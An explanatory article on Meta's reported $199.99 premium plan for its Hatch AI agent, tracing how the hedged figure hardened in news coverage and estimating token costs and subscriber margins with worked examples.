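# The $199.99 monthly plan Meta considered for its Hatch AI agent

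## What was reported about Hatch and its price

Hatch was Meta's internal codename for an AI agent it built for consumers in 2026. In June of that year, the technology news site The Information reported, based on internal documents, that Meta was considering a top plan for the agent at $199.99 a month. Meta had not announced that price. When the company launched the agent in the United States on 8 September, under the name Muse, the most expensive plan cost $100 a month.

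Between June and September, many outlets repeated the $199.99 figure, and some reported it as a settled price. Their coverage draws mainly on two articles by Jyoti Mann of The Information, and the figure comes from the first.

### Agents, tokens and tiers

An AI agent is software that answers questions like a chatbot but also carries out tasks, such as booking a table, buying a present or sending an email from the user's account. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The model reads the request, picks an action such as opening a web page, reads the result and picks the next action, until the task is done or it can get no further.

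An agent's reading and writing costs money, and companies measure it in tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. An agent that works through ten web pages to order dinner uses far more tokens than a chatbot that suggests a recipe. Providers therefore have a reason to limit use, and they usually do so through tiered subscriptions, which offer several plans at fixed monthly prices, often including a free one. More expensive plans allow more use before the service slows, stops or charges extra.

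Meta modeled Hatch on OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Steinberger released it in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Eyes $200-Per-Month Price Tag for Hatch AI Agent*, and it gained more than 3 million users within weeks. Users message OpenClaw on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it handles tasks such as booking meetings or drafting emails while they do something else.

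OpenClaw's drawback is its installation. It runs on the user's own computer, and according to The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026), setting it up means typing commands into a terminal and making decisions about models, credentials and permissions. Few people who work outside software would enjoy that, and someone who gets the permissions wrong may give a program full access to an inbox.

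Meta wanted a version without those steps that would run on Meta's own computers and in apps people already had. PYMNTS expected Hatch to run inside Instagram, where more than 2 billion people spend time each day. Dataconomy reported that Meta had also tried to hire Steinberger, who joined OpenAI instead. Meta did hire the founders of Moltbook, another agent platform.

### The articles of May, June and August

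Mann first described the project on 5 May. People familiar with the work told The Information that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw, that it aimed to begin internal tests by the end of June, and that the name Hatch might change at launch. Meta had built imitations of websites, including DoorDash, Etsy and Outlook, to train the agent. Its engineers were also working on the agent's memory across conversations and its ability to decide when to act, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet. In the 5 May report, Mann linked the project to pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for products that would earn a return on the company's very large spending on AI.

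On 3 June, Mann wrote in The Information that Meta "is considering charging up to $200 a month" for Hatch, "an ambitious target" that would match the top plans of established AI companies. Mann added that the product "could launch with tiered pricing", including a premium plan at $199.99.

Those two sentences are cautiously worded. "Considering" means that Meta had not decided, "up to" makes $200 the top of a range, and "could" leaves open whether there would be tiers at all. The headline was slightly firmer, because "looks to charge" implies that Meta had formed an intention.

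The June article drew on internal documents and one unnamed person, according to PYMNTS, and the premium subscription would have brought higher usage limits. Mann had also seen images of test versions in which Hatch sent emails for its user and did some "vibe coding" (writing a program from a description in everyday language). The documents included a free version and a paid plan called Hatch Plus with larger limits, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*, and Meta was planning a broader American launch for July.

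Hatch did not launch in July. On 24 August in California (25 August in Europe and Asia), Mann reported in The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* that the agent would arrive "as soon as the next several weeks". The documents behind the article also gave October as the target for a new model codenamed Watermelon. The summary The Information published with the article does not include a price.

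Most of the August headlines nevertheless included a price. The Next Web ran its article two days later under a headline that put the launch "within weeks, at up to $199.99". Only the launch date was new, though a reader would naturally assume the price was too. The Next Web credited the twelve-week-old price to the June article and added that "final pricing is not set". It had no newer figure, so its article gives no reason to think that Meta had confirmed or even revisited the price since June.

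### How the figure hardened

The Information itself dropped the first hedge within a day. On 4 June its video programme discussed the story in a segment titled "Meta's $200/Month AI Agent Hatch", which presented the top of a price range as the product's price. The episode description still said "internal plans to charge up to $200 a month". Anyone who saw only the title would not have guessed that the plans included a free version.

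The Decoder kept "could cost up to" in its headline. Four days after the segment, the Chinese web portal Sina published *Meta拟推出“Hatch”人工智能智能体 高端订阅档定价199.99美元/月* (2026), whose headline describes the premium tier as "priced at" $199.99 a month but the agent's release as only planned. Tokenfeed, a news site with a mocking tone, went further and wrote that Meta "will charge you" $200 a month. The text underneath was milder ("preparing to charge up to $200"), but it also wrongly described OpenClaw as Meta's own tool, so it is unreliable on details.

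In late August some outlets again presented the price as tentative. Channel Insider's *Meta Readies Hatch AI Agent With a Possible $200 Premium Tier* (2026) described the premium tier as "potentially costing" $199.99 and said Meta had not publicly confirmed the product, its release date or its price. It also said the tier would offer "advanced capabilities", whereas the June accounts had described higher usage limits. Advanced capabilities would let subscribers do things the free agent cannot, rather than just use the same agent for longer. On the same day, the headline of The News International's *Meta’s new Hatch AI agent* (2026) promised the "price explained", although Meta had not confirmed one.

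Even The Next Web's careful article presents the price as settled at one point. Near the top, it says Meta "has considered" charging up to $199.99. A few lines later, it says the new product "would cost 25 times" as much as Meta's chatbot, omitting both "up to" and "considered". Towards the end, it calls the number "a proposal, not a price list", which is the most exact description anyone gave.

The multiple of 25 is a little unfair because it compares the most expensive plan considered for the agent with the cheapest paid plan for the chatbot, at $7.99. Compared with the more expensive chatbot plan, at $19.99, the multiple is ten.

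Length explains more of the hardening than time does, since some of the firmest wording dates from the first week and some of the most careful from August. Hedges such as "up to" and "is considering" mostly survived in full paragraphs but were dropped from headlines, segment titles and one-line comparisons, where space is limited.

### Meta's "first paid AI product"

The Decoder's headline also described Hatch as Meta's first paid AI product, but Meta had already announced two paid plans for its chatbot, Meta AI, on 27 May, a week before the June article, according to The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*. The plans were part of Meta One, the company's new brand for paid subscriptions.

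Huang had reported even earlier, in The Information's *Meta Is Working on a Paid Version of Its AI Assistant*, that Meta was considering charging for a more advanced version of the chatbot. That article was also based on an internal post, but Huang could not learn the price and warned that the plans might change.

The Decoder has a point, since Hatch was arguably first if a product counts only once it has left testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta would begin testing the chatbot plans only in June, and only in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, so few people, if any, had paid Meta for AI in the first days of that month. In July, a Meta help page still described Meta One as being in limited testing. Meta One fully launched in mid-September, about a week after Hatch.

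Meta was already openly charging for AI in several forms. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*, that the company had confirmed prices for premium AI options, including some for its smart glasses. Hutchinson's *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (2026) followed on 26 August. Meta lists a larger monthly allowance for AI features such as image and video generation among the benefits of its Meta One Premium plan, and the paid tier of Hatch was to offer a similar benefit.

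Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by 17 September, during its phased introduction, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*. That total does not show how many people paid for AI, because it includes trials and because Meta One also covers extras for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp that have little to do with AI, such as custom ringtones. Even so, the total makes it hard to describe Hatch, which had been on sale for nine days, as the product with which Meta began to charge. It is fair to call Hatch Meta's first paid agent for consumers, but the chatbot plans were its first paid AI product.

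### What a price in a planning document can show

The launch of a tiered agent three months later suggests that The Information read the documents correctly. If so, people at Meta were planning by early June to charge subscribers according to how much they used Hatch. They had also written down a specific price, $199.99 a month, in line with the $200 that PYMNTS says OpenAI and Anthropic were charging for their premium subscriptions. The 99-cent ending makes the figure look like a price meant for customers to see, although a planner could also enter it that way in a spreadsheet.

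It is much less clear how serious the proposal was. PYMNTS, The Decoder and The Next Web summarised the reporting, but none of them names the author of the documents, gives their date, or makes clear whether $199.99 was the only option. The phrase "is considering" could describe a figure that Zuckerberg had approved or one that a product manager had suggested to start a discussion.

The figure might also have started as a cost rather than a price. Jeremiah Dillon, who works in product marketing at the data company Confluent, wrote on X that $199.99 would be believable as Meta's average monthly cost per user in fees for Anthropic's Opus model, a remark The Next Web quoted. Meta was using Anthropic's models while it developed the agent. But Dillon was an outsider and was guessing, and his guess fits badly with the June article, which gives $199.99 as the price of a premium subscription with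 higher limits. If Dillon is right, Mann mistook a cost for a price. Meta could have set a subscription price with its costs in mind, but nothing in the published accounts shows how it arrived at this one.

The launch dates in the same reporting give some idea of how far to trust such plans. The July launch reported in the June article slipped to September. The launch "within weeks" reported in the August article came fifteen days later. Two dates are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the expectation that a company's plans are firmer close to a launch than months ahead of it. The price was one of the earlier, less firm plans.

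The Information's report could therefore be correct even though Hatch launched at a lower price, since a company can consider one price and choose another. The lower price also does not show that Meta retreated, whether because of online mockery, its own tests or falling costs. If $199.99 was one of several options in June, Meta may have had no decision to reverse.

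## What a subscriber would have got

A Hatch subscriber paying $199.99 a month would mainly have got more use of an agent that other people could use for free. Accounts of the June documents mention only higher usage limits as a benefit of the top plan, though Channel Insider added "advanced capabilities" in August. The Next Web concluded that Meta would in effect be selling computing power by the month.

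No published account describes email, shopping or any other Hatch function as limited to paying subscribers. Meta One also sells larger allowances. These include more use of a "Thinking mode" for complex questions, according to a Meta help page. The reporters described only parts of the documents, so Meta could still have planned paid-only functions for Hatch.

### The limits

According to The Decoder, the documents set usage limits for the paid plan, Hatch Plus, at five to ten times those of the free version. The Next Web, citing RuntimeWire's summary of The Information's reporting, added that the multiple applied to the free version's daily capacity and that allowances would reset each billing cycle.

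Those details seem to conflict, because a daily limit normally resets every day, but they could both be right if Hatch followed the rules for Meta One. Under those rules, free users of Meta's chatbot who reach the daily limit can try again when it refreshes, while subscribers who run out have to wait for the next billing cycle. Free users of Hatch would then have had a small daily allowance, and subscribers a large monthly one.

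The monthly allowance would then need to equal 150 to 300 free daily allowances, or five to ten for each day of a 30-day month. If it equaled only five to ten in total, subscribers would have got less than free users, who can get 30 a month by coming back every day. This reconstruction is based on a different Meta product, though, and it is still unclear whether Hatch subscribers would have faced a daily limit, a monthly one or both.

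A bigger gap is that none of the accounts gives the size of the free allowance, whether in messages, tasks, tokens or hours. Without that figure, it is hard to tell from "five to ten times" how much work the agent would have done for a subscriber.

### Was Hatch Plus the $199.99 plan?

The Next Web treats Hatch Plus and the $199.99 plan as the same plan. The Decoder mentions both in a short article, and readers would probably assume they were the same, but it never gives a price for Hatch Plus. PYMNTS describes a $199.99 premium subscription but doesn't use the name Hatch Plus. The opening of The Information's June article refers to tiered pricing "including" the $199.99 plan, which could mean several paid plans or one paid plan and a free one.

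The names of Meta's chatbot subscriptions suggest that Hatch Plus and the $199.99 "premium" plan were separate. Those subscriptions are Meta One Plus and Meta One Premium, and Premium is the larger. If Meta followed the same pattern for the agent, Hatch Plus was the cheaper paid plan.

The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If $199.99 bought five to ten times the free allowance, subscribers would have paid $20 to $40 for each free allowance's worth of use. Meta would then have been giving every free user at least $20 worth of use a month at subscribers' rates, which is generous for a product Zuckerberg wanted to offer to billions of people.

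Neither argument is strong. Meta did not have to name its products consistently, and companies often charge subscribers far more than the extra use costs. It is therefore unclear whether Hatch Plus and the $199.99 plan were the same, and the five-to-tenfold multiple is safe to apply only to Hatch Plus.

### What the agent was meant to do

Tool-building, or "vibe coding" in the June article, was the most unusual reported function. Early prototypes displayed the finished programs, such as a fitness tracker and a travel itinerary, on a dashboard. Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks* calls them reusable "skills", so a user could presumably reopen the fitness tracker without asking Hatch to rebuild it.

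Hatch would also schedule appointments and send emails. In early May, TestingCatalog's *Meta prepares Hatch Agent under waitlist and social media skills* (2026) reported traces of image and video generation in Meta's code, and signs that new users would have to join a waiting list. Meta also planned to use the agent in new smart glasses and an AI pendant, according to The Decoder.

The fullest description comes from an internal memo to Meta's employees that Hugh Langley obtained for Business Insider, which published its report on 27 August. According to the memo, the agent had its own computer. This was a virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a data centre's computing power that works like a separate computer. When the agent launched, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that each user's machine was private but ran on Meta's infrastructure.

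The work would happen on that machine rather than on the user's phone, so it could continue after the user closed the app. Someone could ask for a comparison of hotels and come back later to a finished list. According to Drecksler's summary in *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026), the memo's examples were filling in forms, buying things and doing long research tasks. Users would name their agent, choose how it talked and decide what it should watch for. They could also correct its mistakes and expect it to adapt.

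Hatch would ask for approval before payments, bookings and other sensitive steps. That would prevent some expensive mistakes, but it would also limit how much the agent could finish alone. If it found an available restaurant table overnight, it couldn't book it until the user woke up and approved.

The memo partly served to promote Hatch to colleagues. The product manager who circulated it wrote that an agent named Veda had found a dog sitter, bought a Father's Day present and improved the manager's sleep. The memo also claimed that Hatch remembered more than rival products, but the published summaries give no measurements to support this.

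Other employees gave WIRED a more mixed account shortly before the launch. Some said Hatch was effective for booking personal appointments and organising their lives outside work. Others hesitated to connect their own email and calendars because they worried about privacy and about the agent messing up something important. Meta's earlier recording of employees' keystrokes to train AI had added to those worries. The testers also said Hatch used more tokens than ordinary chatbots and older coding assistants, so a subscriber could reach the same usage limit sooner with Hatch than with a chatbot.

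### Which services it would reach

The reports disagree about the outside services. Digital Today lists Reddit along with DoorDash, Etsy and Outlook, the three services Meta had imitated for training. Channel Insider and The News International list those four and Yelp. The August memo instead lists email, calendars, Spotify, Instagram and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. Email is the only clear overlap, and The Next Web noted that Meta had confirmed neither list.

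The earlier list seems to cover websites on which Meta taught the agent to click and type as a person would, while the memo's list covers accounts that a user could connect. An agent with its own browser can try to order from DoorDash without an agreement between DoorDash and Meta, although DoorDash could try to block it. Channel Insider reported in late August that none of the companies on the earlier list had announced an integration. Someone considering the plan for one particular service could not have relied on either list.

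### One week of use

An invented example shows what higher limits might have changed. Suppose a user asks the agent to check email every hour, plan a trip on Wednesday and build a packing-list tool on Saturday. Suppose also that each email check counts as one unit of work and that the free plan allows 30 units a day.

| Job | Units each time | Units in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Checking email every hour | 1 | 168 |
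| Planning the trip | 90 | 90 |
| Building the packing-list tool | 60 | 60 |

The email checks are the smallest job but use more than half of the week's 318 units, because the agent repeats them day and night. They take 24 of the 30 free units each day and leave six for everything else. At that rate, the trip would take 15 days to plan and the tool another ten to build. If the user switched off the email checks, the agent could plan the trip in three days and build the tool in two more.

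With five times the free limit, or 150 units a day, the user would not have to choose, because Wednesday's work takes 114 units and Saturday's takes 84. A tenfold limit would make no difference this week. It would help if the user wanted the trip and the tool on the same day, since together they take 174 units.

A monthly allowance would easily cover that busy day. Five times the free use would be 4,500 units over 30 days, and a month of such weeks would use about 30% of them. Only much heavier users would face a drawback, since someone who used up the allowance by day 20 would have to wait ten days for more, instead of until the next morning under a daily limit.

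These results depend on how Meta counted use. If it counted requests rather than the work each one required, planning the whole trip might count for no more than asking one question. Instead of subscribing, the free user could also have email checked every four hours. That would take six units a day and leave enough to plan the trip in four days, so a paid plan would mostly have saved this user waiting time.

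### Running OpenClaw instead

People willing to run OpenClaw themselves could already use it to do much of this without a subscription. Installation can begin with a single command, and BitLaunch, a hosting company, considers it easier than installing many other AI tools that run on a user's own machine. But BitLaunch warns that the installer does not explain its options or how to get an API key, the code that lets a program use a company's model, with usage billed to the user's account.

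The later steps take more work. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, a guide to running OpenClaw with a private model, has users read a security disclaimer, start a model server and then configure OpenClaw. *How to Deploy Your Own 24x7 AI Agent using OpenClaw*, from freeCodeCamp, points out that anyone who connects OpenClaw to a chat app must also keep it online. A laptop that sleeps overnight would miss the hourly email checks, so the user needs a machine that stays on or a rented server.

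Security is a harder problem than installation. OpenClaw runs with its user's permissions and had ten publicly catalogued security flaws in six months, according to ClawDocs' *Introduction to OpenClaw*. BitLaunch advises against installing it on any device that holds personal data and recommends a rented server. BitLaunch stands to gain from that advice, but ClawDocs also warns that the program is not secure by default. A separate server protects the files on the user's laptop but not the inbox, which the agent needs to read wherever it runs.

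With Hatch, Meta would have maintained the machine, the software and the connection to a model. In return, users would have had to trust Meta with their accounts, which some of its own employees were reluctant to do. An OpenClaw user can choose the model provider, or run a model at home and send nothing to an AI company.

OpenClaw is free, but most users pay for the model it runs on. In April, the reference site opcldatabase.pages.dev (2026) put the typical monthly bill at about $7 with a cheap model and $20 otherwise. Individual bills vary far more. VibeCodeHQ's *OpenClaw* describes one user who spent $500 in a week and another who paid nothing each month by running the agent on their own Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. Bills can also rise without any change in use if the model provider raises its prices. PYMNTS reported that many OpenClaw users lost an affordable option when Anthropic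 did this.

For someone with a $20 monthly model bill, the top Hatch plan would have cost about $180 a month more, in exchange for not having to set up and maintain OpenClaw. The free version, or a cheaper plan if Meta offered one, would have been a more sensible comparison. The user who spent $500 in a week might have found $199.99 a month cheap, provided the allowance covered the same work. If the allowance ran out and Hatch followed Meta One's rules, the agent would have stopped until the next billing cycle, whereas OpenClaw would have kept working and adding to the bill.

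## What an agent costs to run

Whether $199.99 a month was a high price for Hatch depends partly on what Meta would have spent to serve each subscriber. Most of that spending would probably have gone on tokens. Agents use so many tokens mainly because the model has to reread the whole record of the task at every step.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software must resend everything each time. If a user asks for a dentist with a free appointment on Thursday, the first call contains that request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and notes about the user. If the model's output calls for a web search, the second call contains all of that plus the search results. Engineers call this growing text the context.

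A chatbot rereads its conversation too, each time the user writes. But a user might write five messages in an evening, while an agent can take thirty steps before anyone looks at the screen. If the context starts at S tokens and every step adds d more, then over n steps the model reads this many tokens:

nS + d·n(n − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a context of 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 at each step, its context reaches 107,000 tokens by the thirtieth step, about the length of a novel. By then the model has processed 1.9 million tokens in total, because it processes the earlier ones again at every step. After sixty steps the total is 6.5 million, more than three times as much for twice as many steps.

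The additions are invented, but the starting figure is realistic. *Meta Muse Code pricing* (Nugraha, 2026) quotes a developer who typed "hi" into Muse Code, Meta's agent for programmers, and used 20,400 tokens.

Web pages and mistakes add more text to the context. If a booking form rejects a date, the agent tries another, and the record of the failed attempt stays in the context for the model to reread. The model may also write out its reasoning before each action, which uses output tokens, the most expensive kind. Some agents split a job among several copies of the model, each with its own context. Muse Code does this by default, and according to Nugraha it also runs three background agents that make their own model calls. Meta has not said whether its consumer agent works the same way.

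Some consumer jobs need a lot of computing from the start. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg described using Muse as a martial arts coach. Cameras film him in his gym, and the agent writes its own video-processing program, extracts still frames and gives him feedback in the one-minute breaks between rounds. That must take far more computing than finding a dentist, though each is one request from one user.

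Each user's virtual machine adds a cost separate from that of tokens. It uses processors and memory while the agent waits for a page to load, and it needs storage even when the agent is idle. None of the published accounts gives a figure for this cost.

### What researchers have measured

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that agents used to fix software bugs. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted 500 tasks four times using the same agent software, OpenHands. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

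On average, a repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-message conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. The researchers call the growth in input exponential. With steady additions it is closer to quadratic, as in the formula above, but that is still enough to produce totals in the millions of tokens.

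I would not apply the 1,200 figure to booking a dentist's appointment. Repairing software means reading a lot of code, and the chat sample dates from 2023, when conversations with a model may well have been shorter.

The variation matters at least as much as the average for a company that wants to charge a fixed price. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. When the same model repeated the same task, its most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The extra spending did little to raise success rates, which levelled off while the agents reopened and re-edited files they had already dealt with.

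Expensive jobs were also hard to predict. About 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair of over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates were mostly too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the records of newer agents and mark what they could have done without. It marked roughly 18% of the output. Some of that was padding or repetition, and some came from fetching the same information twice, but most came from detours that looked reasonable when the agent took them.

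The researchers then checked the marking by deleting repeated and padded reasoning while agents were still working. On software repairs, removing 41% of the reasoning barely changed the success rate. On MCP-Atlas, a set of general tool-use tasks closer to Hatch's intended use, removing 46% lowered the success rate from 65% to 62.3%. So agents do produce wasteful reasoning, but removing it may make them slightly less successful.

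Some of the cost came from the software around the model. OpenClaw and two other agent programs started software repairs in the wrong programming environment, which led to errors and repeated retries. A small number of runs also took far more steps than the rest. On MCP-Atlas, about 10% of OpenHands runs accounted for 73% of its steps.

### Cached input

Rereading costs much less than you would expect from the raw totals. Once a model has processed the beginning of a text, the provider can store the results and reuse them at the next step, so only the new material at the end needs full processing. Providers call the stored part cached input and charge much less for it. For GPT-5, Bai and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $1.25 for fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output.

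*Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on using agents to develop interpretability tools, counts cached tokens separately because the total token count is a poor measure of computing. Cached tokens make up most of an agent's total, but both Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth as much for them as for fresh input. They are so numerous that cached input was still the largest item at every stage of the work when Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

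Meta's prices give a similar result for the thirty-step job, assuming the model writes 500 of the 3,000 tokens that each step adds. According to Nugraha, the company's standard developer prices for Muse Spark 1.2 in August, per million tokens, were $1.25 for fresh input, 15 cents for cached input and $4.25 for output.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 107,000 | $1.25 | $0.13 |
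| Cached input | 1,798,000 | $0.15 | $0.27 |
| Output | 15,000 | $4.25 | $0.06 |

The job costs about 47 cents, or 24 cents per million tokens. Without caching it would cost $2.45. This is a fairly light job for an agent. The coding tasks in one independent index cost about $1.40 each with the earlier Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

Caching works less well for an agent that runs only occasionally, because stored results expire. The Claude prices in the repair study were for a cache that lasts five minutes, so an hourly email check would be billed at the full input price each time. Meta lets developers request 24-hour storage at no extra charge, which would suit a personal agent much better.

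### The margin on one subscriber

What a company earns from one subscriber in a month, before staff, marketing and the cost of training the model, is

P(1 − f) − u·A·c − v

P is the price of the plan, and f is the share of it that goes to payment or app-store fees. A is the allowance in tokens, u is the share of the allowance the subscriber uses, and c is the cost per token. The virtual machine costs v. The company chooses P and A and can estimate f, c and v, but it doesn't know u until the end of the month.

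Published accounts of the June documents give no figure for the free limit. When Muse launched on 8 September, Zuckerberg wrote that it would be free for "up to 100M tokens per week" (quoted in Samiadjie, 2026, *Meta Muse pricing*), or about 433 million a month. Hatch Plus was to have five to ten times the free limit, which would be between 2.2 and 4.3 billion tokens a month.

If $199.99 bought that much and a subscriber used all of it, Meta would have broken even at a cost of about 5 to 9 cents per million tokens. A 3% card fee and an assumed $5 a month for the machine would lower that to between 4 and 9 cents. If an app store took 30% instead of the card fee, it would be between 3 and 6 cents.

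This calculation combines a multiple planned by June with a free allowance announced in September, and it assumes that Hatch Plus was the $199.99 plan, which is uncertain. Meta may have been considering a much smaller free allowance in June. If it was a tenth as large, the break-even cost would be ten times higher, at 46 to 92 cents per million before fees, and $199.99 would seem to cover the cost easily.

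The number of jobs a free user can run also depends on whether Meta counts cached input as tokens used. If it does, as the formula assumes, the thirty-step job uses 1.9 million tokens and a free user can run about 52 such jobs a week. If it doesn't, the same job uses only 122,000 tokens and a free user can run about 820. At Meta's standard developer prices, 820 jobs a week would cost more than $1,600 a month. I doubt Meta would give everyone that much for free, so it probably counts cached input, but this is unclear from Zuckerberg's post.

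### What Meta charges developers

Meta's price list is the nearest public guide to c. Muse Spark's standard price exceeds the limit of 9 cents per million tokens whatever the mix of tokens, because even cached input, the cheapest kind, costs 15 cents per million.

But Meta sells the same model at a second, "contributor" price to developers who let the company use their data to improve its products. They pay 10 cents per million tokens of fresh input, 0.2 cents for cached input and 20 cents for output. On 9 November, Meta also released Muse Ember, a small model for routine agent work, priced at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, according to its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

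The table applies these prices to the token mix of the thirty-step job. For comparison, it includes Claude Opus at the prices Nugraha lists for Opus 5, $5 for input and $25 for output, with cached input at a tenth of the input price.

| Price list | Average per million tokens | Free allowance, fully used | Five times that | Ten times that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, contributor | $0.009 | $4 | $20 | $39 |
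| Muse Ember, no discount for cached input | $0.10 | $43 | $217 | $433 |
| Muse Spark, standard | $0.24 | $104 | $520 | $1,040 |
| Claude Opus | $0.94 | $407 | $2,037 | $4,073 |

A subscriber who used ten times the free allowance would have cost Meta $39 in tokens at the contributor price, leaving it a large profit, but $1,040 at the standard price.

We can't infer from either price what Meta pays to run the model. Processing the same text can hardly cost Meta a twelfth as much because the customer has agreed to share it, so at least one of the prices must be far from cost. The contributor price may be below cost, with the data making up the difference. The standard price may include a large profit, although Meta has presented itself as the cheap option. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that when Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July, Zuckerberg promised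 "aggressive pricing" and accused other laboratories of charging "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which would let it sell below cost for a long time.

Muse looks more like the contributor arrangement, because Axios reported that Meta can use what people ask the agent unless they opt out. If Meta valued that data as highly as it seems to value developers' data, it could accept a lower profit margin on subscribers, or none.

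The cost of running the agent also depends on whether Meta has spare chips. While it does, serving one more user costs little beyond electricity. Once the chips are full, every token used by a Hatch subscriber is one Meta can't sell to a developer, so the right figure for c is, after all, the price the developer would have paid. On Meta's earnings call in October, Zuckerberg said that a company with leading models should take on as much high-margin work of this kind as it can, according to the AI-assisted Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). He also expected the consumer agent to use a great deal of computing in the near term, so Hatch and developer sales may well compete for chips.

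### A few heavy users

Suppose tokens cost Meta 24 cents per million and the $199.99 plan included ten times the free allowance, still assuming the 3% fee and the $5 machine. One subscriber uses a tenth of the plan's allowance and another uses all of it.

| | Uses a tenth | Uses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the fee | $194 | $194 |
| Tokens | $104 | $1,040 |
| Virtual machine | $5 | $5 |
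| Margin | $85 | −$851 |

It takes ten subscribers who use a tenth of their allowance to cover Meta's loss on one who uses all of it. If 10 of every 100 subscribers used their full allowance and the other 90 used a tenth, Meta would lose about $860 a month on the group, even though average use would be only 19% of the allowance.

A tenth is a generously low assumption for the light users, because it equals the free allowance. Anyone who used less could have got the same amount of work done for free, so a plan that sells only volume attracts the people who cost the most to serve. A gym can rely on members who pay but don't come, which is harder for a plan whose light users have a free alternative.

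At the launch, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free plan should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions for heavy users "help us cover the compute costs". The word "help" suggests that he did not expect subscriptions to cover all of those costs. On the same assumptions, a free user who used 5% of the free allowance and had a $5 machine would cost about $10 a month, and the margin on one light subscriber would cover the cost of eight such users.

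However, a subscriber would have to run about 75 thirty-step jobs every day of the month to use ten times the free allowance. Few people would type that many requests, so the subscribers who came close would mostly be those who set the agent to watch prices or inboxes around the clock, or who gave it much longer jobs. If only a small number of subscribers did this, the plan could have been profitable at $199.99 even at Meta's standard token price.

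The allowance also limits what a subscriber could cost in a month to A·c + v, whereas someone who pays for tokens directly has no such limit. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in one month by running agents at scale, according to The Next Web. That equals the full monthly price of about 6,500 subscriptions at $199.99. Steinberger is not a typical customer, but his bill suggests why a company would want a limit even on its most expensive plan.

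Bai and colleagues doubt that fixed prices suit agents. They argue that subscriptions work for chatbots because a typical user's consumption is predictable and bounded. For agents, they expect charging by consumption to remain the most practical method until agents can forecast their own costs. A tiered plan with an allowance is a compromise, since it fixes the subscriber's bill in advance and limits how much the company can lose.

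### Could $199.99 have been an Anthropic bill?

Jeremiah Dillon guessed that $199.99 was Meta's monthly Anthropic bill per user. The arithmetic is plausible, but the guess is weaker as an explanation of the price. The Next Web noted that in May Hatch was running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Opus 4.6 cost the same as the later Opus in the table, the thirty-step job would cost $1.81, and $199.99 would pay for about 110 such jobs a month, or fewer than four a day. An employee testing Hatch seriously could easily have used that much, although the money would have covered more jobs if some of the work went to the cheaper Sonnet model.

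On the October call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, named the cost of AI tokens bought from other companies as one reason expenses rose in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney. That spending presumably covers many uses other than Hatch, such as coding tools for Meta's engineers, and Li did not say how much of it, if any, was for Hatch.

Meta planned to move the agent to its own Muse Spark models before the launch, and it did. Any bill from Anthropic was therefore a temporary development cost and a poor basis for a consumer price. At Meta's standard developer price, the same 110 jobs would have cost about $52. Meta's own cost may have been lower still, since it no longer had to pay another company's margin.

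The Anthropic fees might still have influenced the June figure indirectly. If Muse Spark was not yet good enough to run the agent, someone at Meta may have wanted a price that would still cover costs if the agent launched on Claude. The published accounts contain no evidence of this, and the $199.99 plan would have needed a far smaller allowance than the one calculated above. At Opus prices, $199.99 would have covered less than half of the free allowance that Meta announced in September.

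### The tenfold forecast

Muse was still expensive to run in October. Zuckerberg told investors that it used a lot of computing power but that he expected its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, Eastmoney reported. Muse could then become profitable once its revenue grew, and highly profitable within a few years if its efficiency kept improving.

A tenfold gain would cut the price of tokens in the example above from 24 to 2.4 cents per million. The subscriber who used everything would then cost Meta $104 in tokens instead of $1,040, and Meta would earn $85 instead of losing $851.

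Cutting the 18% of output that Zeng and colleagues identified as removable would reduce output costs by about the same share, and the shorter context would also save some rereading. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from cheaper tokens, and smaller models are the obvious source. Standard Muse Spark costs developers 12.5 times as much as Muse Ember for fresh input and 8.5 times as much for output. If Meta sent the routine steps of a job to a model like Ember and kept the larger one for difficult decisions, it could achieve much of the gain, provided the small model didn't make mistakes that the agent then had to repair. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on smaller, more efficient models for personal agents.

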